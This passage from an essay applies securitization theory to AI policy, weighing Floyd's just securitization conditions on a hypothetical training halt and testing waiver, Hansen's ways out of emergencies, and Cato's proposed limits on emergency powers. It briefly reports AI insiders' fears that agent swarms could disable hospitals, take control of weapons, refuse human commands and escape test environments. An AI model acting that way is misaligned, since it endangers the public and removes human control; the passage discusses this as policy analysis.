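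| Officials redefine the danger as a rival or delay | Plausible | Aschenbrenner makes this step in print, and Clayton calls the risk of not being first high | An official who first accepted the danger of AI itself and then changed the subject |
| Someone waives review in the name of survival | Unsupported for reviews of AI models | Faster permits for data centres, and the federal challenge to state AI laws | A model review that an official lifted on this ground |

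The grades for authority and redefinition would rise if internal documents showed officials citing the advocates' warnings. The grade for waivers is based on a short record, because few binding reviews of AI models exist and most are new. Secrecy also makes waivers in intelligence agencies and the armed forces hard to find. The lack of known cases is therefore only modest evidence that waivers are rare, but it does not support the claim that advocates have already caused them.

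## When exceptional measures are justified and how they end

Governments can break their own rules to restrain AI as well as to speed it up. A president who waives a test to beat a rival steps outside normal politics, and so does one who, without legal authority, orders companies to stop training models. Many safety advocates would object only to the waiver. To be consistent, they need a reason for treating the two differently.

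### The case for emergency action

Normal politics is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will start in December 2027, more than six years later. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year, a legislature that waits for a disaster before drafting a law will act too late.

Some people inside AI companies describe similar dangers. The Cato Institute reports remarks from The Curve, a gathering of AI researchers and commentators near San Francisco in October 2026. One employee of an AI company speculated that swarms of agents could take hospital systems offline. Another expected agents to gain control of weapons and refuse human commands. Most attendees seemed to agree that they hadn't seen enough evidence that companies could keep agents inside test environments. Because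 these remarks are anonymous and second-hand, they are better evidence of insiders' concern than of the dangers themselves.

Refusing to treat a danger as an emergency can also be a mistake. Governments often improve safety rules after an accident, as American nuclear regulators did after Three Mile Island, but nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. Lewis-Jones makes this argument about nuclear war in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*. He wants states to put humanity's survival above deterrence, even if that requires a world government to control the weapons. He writes that if they fail, this will become clear only after the war. He also concedes that any harm from action on this scale would be global.

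The Copenhagen School worries about what emergencies do to decision-making. The political scientist Rita Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, quotes Wæver's view that every securitization makes action look necessary, narrows the choices and gives more power to a small elite. With AI, the loss of debate would also make mistakes more likely, because outsiders often notice errors that officials miss. After the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could answer publicly that older models found the same flaws, which a secrecy order would have prevented.

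### Floyd's conditions

Floyd accepts that securitization often does harm, but in *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize* (2019) she calls a general preference for desecuritization "impractical in the face of real threats". In a 2011 article she proposed three conditions for a justified securitization: a real threat to survival, a referent object worth protecting and a response that fits the threat. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she expanded them into *just securitization theory*, modelled on the just war tradition.

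She uses "securitization" more narrowly than Wæver. For her it includes the measures themselves, and she is mainly concerned with measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable because of the harm or violence they cause or risk. She sets five conditions for starting:

- A real threat. With a "sufficiently high probability", something endangers the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a non-human species or individual people.
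- A worthy referent object. Human beings qualify because they are valuable in themselves. A state qualifies only if it meets its people's basic needs to a minimum level and respects the needs of outsiders.
- Right intention. Those who act sincerely want to protect the object they named.
- Proportionality. They expect more good than harm, and the only good they may count is the removal of the threat.
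- Chance of success. The evidence suggests that exceptional measures have a better chance of removing the threat than less harmful ones.

While the emergency lasts, officials should aim their measures only at the threat that justified them. The measures should work, cause as little overall harm as possible, and do less harm to the referent object than abandoning them would. Officials must also respect a limited number of human rights.

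Officials must end the emergency once the threat and any new threats related to it are gone. If the emergency was unjust from the start, they must end it immediately. Floyd wants them to announce the end publicly if possible, stop using security language and emergency measures at once, and repair the damage so that the emergency doesn't return.

The requirement of a real threat matters most. Floyd (2019), in *Just Initiation of Securitization*, follows the just war scholar Jeff McMahan in giving just cause priority, because no other condition can be met without it. Wæver, by contrast, left open whether the threat was real. In the case of Iraq, Floyd would ask whether Saddam Hussein's government really endangered anyone's survival. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, so Blair seems to have lacked a just reason, though if he was sincere, that might partly excuse him.

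Floyd sets no condition about who may act, because bodies other than states can securitize too. She argues that the conditions on referent object and intention already rule out people who act for their own benefit. But those conditions don't rule out a sincere fanatic. If an activist attacked a data centre to save humanity, the attack would have to be unjustified for other reasons, most likely because it would do little to stop AI and legal campaigning has better prospects.

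### From permission to duty

Meeting the five conditions gives officials permission to act, but they may still choose something milder. In *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd (2024) argues that this permission becomes a duty only after officials have tried less harmful options at least once and seen them fail (chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*). Trying an option gives much better evidence than predicting its result, and may reduce the danger even without removing it. In another chapter, *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, she argues that states then have an overriding duty to protect the people in their own territory.

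Floyd considered two other versions of this "last resort" rule. A strict version would require governments to exhaust every alternative, which is impossible because they can always negotiate for another week. A weak version would create a duty to use exceptional measures as soon as they looked like the best option, but then they would no longer be a last resort. She concedes that her middle version could cause harm by delaying the best response, so she makes an exception when officials already know that the alternatives won't work. For example, a government under missile attack doesn't have to try diplomacy before it shoots the missiles down.

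For AI, it is hard to decide which alternatives count and how long to give them. There is no agreement on how many incidents would show that voluntary testing has failed. The missile exception would cover a swarm that is already disabling power stations, but probably not a forecast that one will do so next year.

### Disagreement about the threat

Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that Floyd's theory does not account for how complex it is to evaluate threats. This is a serious problem for AI because specialists disagree widely about the chance of extinction, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Officials who must first establish that the threat is real may therefore never feel entitled to act, or may choose the experts who agree with them.

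Floyd would probably reply that she requires a threat to be sufficiently probable, not certain. She judges the chance of success by the available evidence, and could judge the probability of the threat the same way. A danger can be real even though experts argue about it. But her definition gives no number, so two people who both accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction could still disagree about whether it is high enough.

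Her definition is a better solution because it covers more than extinction. If AI agents repeatedly attacked hospitals, investigators could study the logs and estimate how many lives another attack would endanger, without settling whether AI will ever kill everyone. The definition also helps those who fear a rival, because it counts the loss of a democratic system of government as an existential threat.

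The kind of threat matters too. Floyd distinguishes threats that somebody intends, such as a terrorist attack, from those that people cause unintentionally and those that are natural. She expects governments to agree more easily about an asteroid or an Ebola outbreak than about a war like Syria's. She would probably classify AI that escapes control as harmful neglect, even though it might look like a natural disaster, because a company built it and could have taken precautions. Officials still have ordinary options as long as somebody can persuade or order the company to stop.

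The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials would use Floyd's conditions at all, because in a crisis they feel they have no time to weigh evidence and often deny that they are doing anything exceptional. Floyd takes the point about time more seriously, but replies that in Britain about two weeks passed between the first request that people with coronavirus symptoms stay at home and the legal start of lockdown. She also hopes her conditions could gradually influence leaders as the laws of war do, since even governments that start wars usually try to justify them. An attack by AI agents could unfold much faster than a pandemic, so officials would need to work through the conditions beforehand.

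Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, thinks Floyd's analytical approach limits how far her ideas apply. The security scholar Paul Roe and the lawyer Fiona de Londras see another limit in that governments often manage threats through laws and routines that never amount to emergency measures. Floyd agrees that these laws and routines also need ethical scrutiny. Her conditions would not cover the European Union's postponement of its AI duties, for example, because legislators adopted it in the ordinary way.

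### A halt and a waiver

Two invented cases illustrate the conditions. In the first, AI agents built by an American company shut down hospital computers in three states. The president orders all American companies to stop training their most capable models for 60 days while investigators look for the cause, although no law gives him this power.

In the other case, Congress has passed a law that requires 60 days of testing before a company releases a powerful model. Intelligence agencies report that a Chinese company is two months behind the leading American company. The president, again without legal authority, suspends the law for that American company's next model and declares that the nation's survival depends on staying ahead.

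| Floyd's condition | Halt to training | Waiver of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | Depends on whether such agents could strike again on a dangerous scale | Depends on whether the rival's success would endanger the country's people or political order |
| Worthy referent object | Passes: hospital patients and the public | Passes for the country, but not for its lead as such |
| Right intention | Fails if officials mainly want to punish a company | Fails if they mainly want to help a company sell sooner |
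| Proportionality | Probably passes if the threat is real | Depends on the dangers of the model and of the rival |
| Chance of success | Depends on whether stopping one company would be enough | Probably fails |
| Measures aimed only at the threat | Passes if limited to similar systems | Fails if it also covers ordinary commercial use |
| Effective, with least harm | Depends on whether the investigation needs 60 days | Fails if the untested model endangers the people it should protect |
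| Respect for human rights | Probably passes | Depends on how officials use the model |
| A clear end | Passes if investigators can find and fix the cause | Doubtful, because the rivalry continues |

Floyd's rule about which benefits count makes the waiver harder to justify than it first appears. Releasing a model two months early might earn its developer billions of dollars and help doctors and engineers, but the president's stated aim is to protect the nation from a rival, so none of these benefits count, while all the expected harm does. For the halt, the president would likewise have to count any delay to medical research as a harm.

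The case for the waiver is weakest when its chance of success is compared with that of milder options. A pre-release test delays the release of a finished model, but the company can work on the next one in the meantime. Two months of testing would therefore reduce the United States' technical lead by much less than two months. The government could also hire more testers, cut the test to nearer the week Hendrycks suggested, or better protect the model's weights from theft.

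The case for the halt depends largely on why the agents attacked. Stopping one company would be enough if it had configured its systems badly, but only a general halt would help if the cause was a training method that every company uses. The president won't know the cause on the first day, so he could reasonably stop every company for a week and then narrow the order as investigators learn more. He would have no duty to order a halt if the companies had already stopped voluntarily and nothing suggested that they would restart too soon.

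Different facts could reverse these results. Suppose a cyberattack is spreading through hospitals and an untested model is the only tool that can find the flaw in time. A waiver that lets a few supervised defenders use the model until the attack ends could meet all of Floyd's conditions. A halt that continues for two years after investigators have fixed the cause would violate them. Safety advocates who want to defend the halt but not the waiver therefore have to argue from the facts of each case.

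### Four ways out of an emergency

Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, identified four ways issues leave emergency politics. They are ideal types, so a real case may combine several.

In *change through stabilisation*, rivals reassure each other while their conflict continues in the background, as the superpowers did during Cold War détente. The United States and China could keep competing over AI but agree to report incidents and stop treating every advance as preparation for an attack. Hansen worries that this form protects those who already hold power, because each side has to accept the other as legitimate. An agreement over AI might also secure the position of the few companies that lead the field.

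One fear can also take the place of another, which Hansen calls *replacement*. Turkey stopped treating its relations with Syria and Iran as a security matter while it began to treat northern Iraq as one. If American leaders taught the public to fear Chinese AI instead of AI itself, officials might end a halt and start granting waivers, but the emergency would continue in another form. Andreas Behnke believes replacement always happens because political communities need enemies.

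Hansen thinks it matters what the new threat is. Wæver argued that Europe had come to treat its own violent past as the threat, which encouraged its states to cooperate. Governments could similarly treat a repeat of their own AI accidents as the main threat, which would give them a reason to keep testing.

*Rearticulation* means solving the problem that caused the alarm. Denmark fought wars over its border with the German lands in 1848–50 and 1864, but a referendum in 1920 and later policies for the minorities on each side made the border an ordinary matter. For AI, a solution might combine reliable tests, clear liability for damage and an agreement between the leading states, with inspections. Legislators could then argue about costs as they do with aircraft or medicines. Riskification, with its lasting precautions, could be a step toward such a solution. Hansen warns that no such solution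 is final. Politicians can revive an old conflict, and a new generation of models could make the existing tests useless.

The most worrying form is *silencing*, in which an issue disappears from view. Hansen takes her example from Megan MacKenzie's study of Sierra Leone after its civil war. Aid programmes treated male former fighters as a danger to peace and paid to help them return to civilian life. International bodies and their local partners described the women who had fought as camp followers or sex slaves, so these women no longer counted as a security problem and received less help, although their own problems remained.

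A government could silence discussion of AI's dangers by classifying incident reports, closing its testing centre and no longer mentioning loss of control. Because it would then be using no emergency powers, someone who looked only for exceptional measures would conclude that normal politics had returned. The models would be as dangerous as before, and the public would know less about them. Researchers could distinguish silencing from a real solution by checking whether test results and incident reports are still published and whether they show improvement.

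Floyd and Hansen disagree about announcing the end of securitization. Hansen writes that nobody can desecuritize an issue by declaring that it is no longer a threat, because the declaration still uses the language of security. Floyd prefers a public declaration. For AI, Floyd's advice seems better where officials hold special powers, because a formal end lets companies and courts know when those powers stop. Hansen's point applies more to public fear, which a speech about safety can easily prolong.

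### Limits on emergency powers

In October 2026 the Cato Institute proposed four limits on state governors' use of emergency powers over AI, covering the trigger, legislative approval, duration and scope. Legislatures could also provide for reviews that no emergency power may suspend, and require published reasons that someone later examines.

| Limit | Failure it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
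| Objective trigger | An emergency based on public fear or an unchecked warning | The time independent experts need, perhaps days |
| Legislative approval | A governor ruling alone once legislators can meet | None at first; measures lapse if approval comes late |
| Fixed duration | Powers that outlast the danger | None at first; each renewal takes a vote |
| Limited scope | Use of powers unrelated to the incident | None for listed powers; a new law for any others |
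| Protected reviews | Release of an untested model under pressure | The full length of the protected test |
| Published reasons and later review | Hidden or dishonest grounds | Very little, since most of the work comes afterwards |

Cato wants a governor to have verifiable findings before declaring an emergency, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. A company's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. This would stop a company from creating an emergency to hurt its competitors, but an internal warning may be the earliest sign of a real disaster. Cato says that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours, which seems too optimistic if experts must report first. A legislature could solve this by allowing a declaration of two or three days while the experts work.

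Under Cato's proposal, a declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. By contrast, a national emergency now continues if Congress does nothing.

Cato takes its examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, and Cato wants states to limit emergency powers for AI before anyone uses them. It would also exclude the most sweeping powers, such as taking private property or suspending unrelated laws.

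These limits would apply equally to a governor who ordered a halt and one who granted a waiver. They would not have affected the federal order to restrict Claude Fable 5 or the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, because neither relied on an emergency declaration. Congress would have to limit export control and procurement powers separately.

Human rights law provides a model for protected reviews. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 lets governments restrict some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it does not let them relax the bans on torture and slavery. A legislature could similarly protect a few tests, such as tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons or escapes its operators' control. In the case of the spreading hospital attack, a week's delay for testing might lead to deaths, so protected tests should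 be few and short. The protections would bind only the executive, because a later legislature could repeal them.

Under the Covenant, a government that restricts rights must also immediately tell other states which rights it has restricted and why. A similar rule could require an official who waives an AI review to name the review, the threat, the milder options considered and the date the waiver ends. Outsiders could then judge the decision by conditions like Floyd's. If the evidence is secret, a judge or an inspector with a security clearance could read the official's full statement.

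Later review works better for a halt than for a waiver. If a court finds that a halt was unjustified, companies can resume training and the government can compensate them. But by the time a court finds that a waiver was unjustified, other people may already have copied the model's weights, and the court cannot recover those copies.
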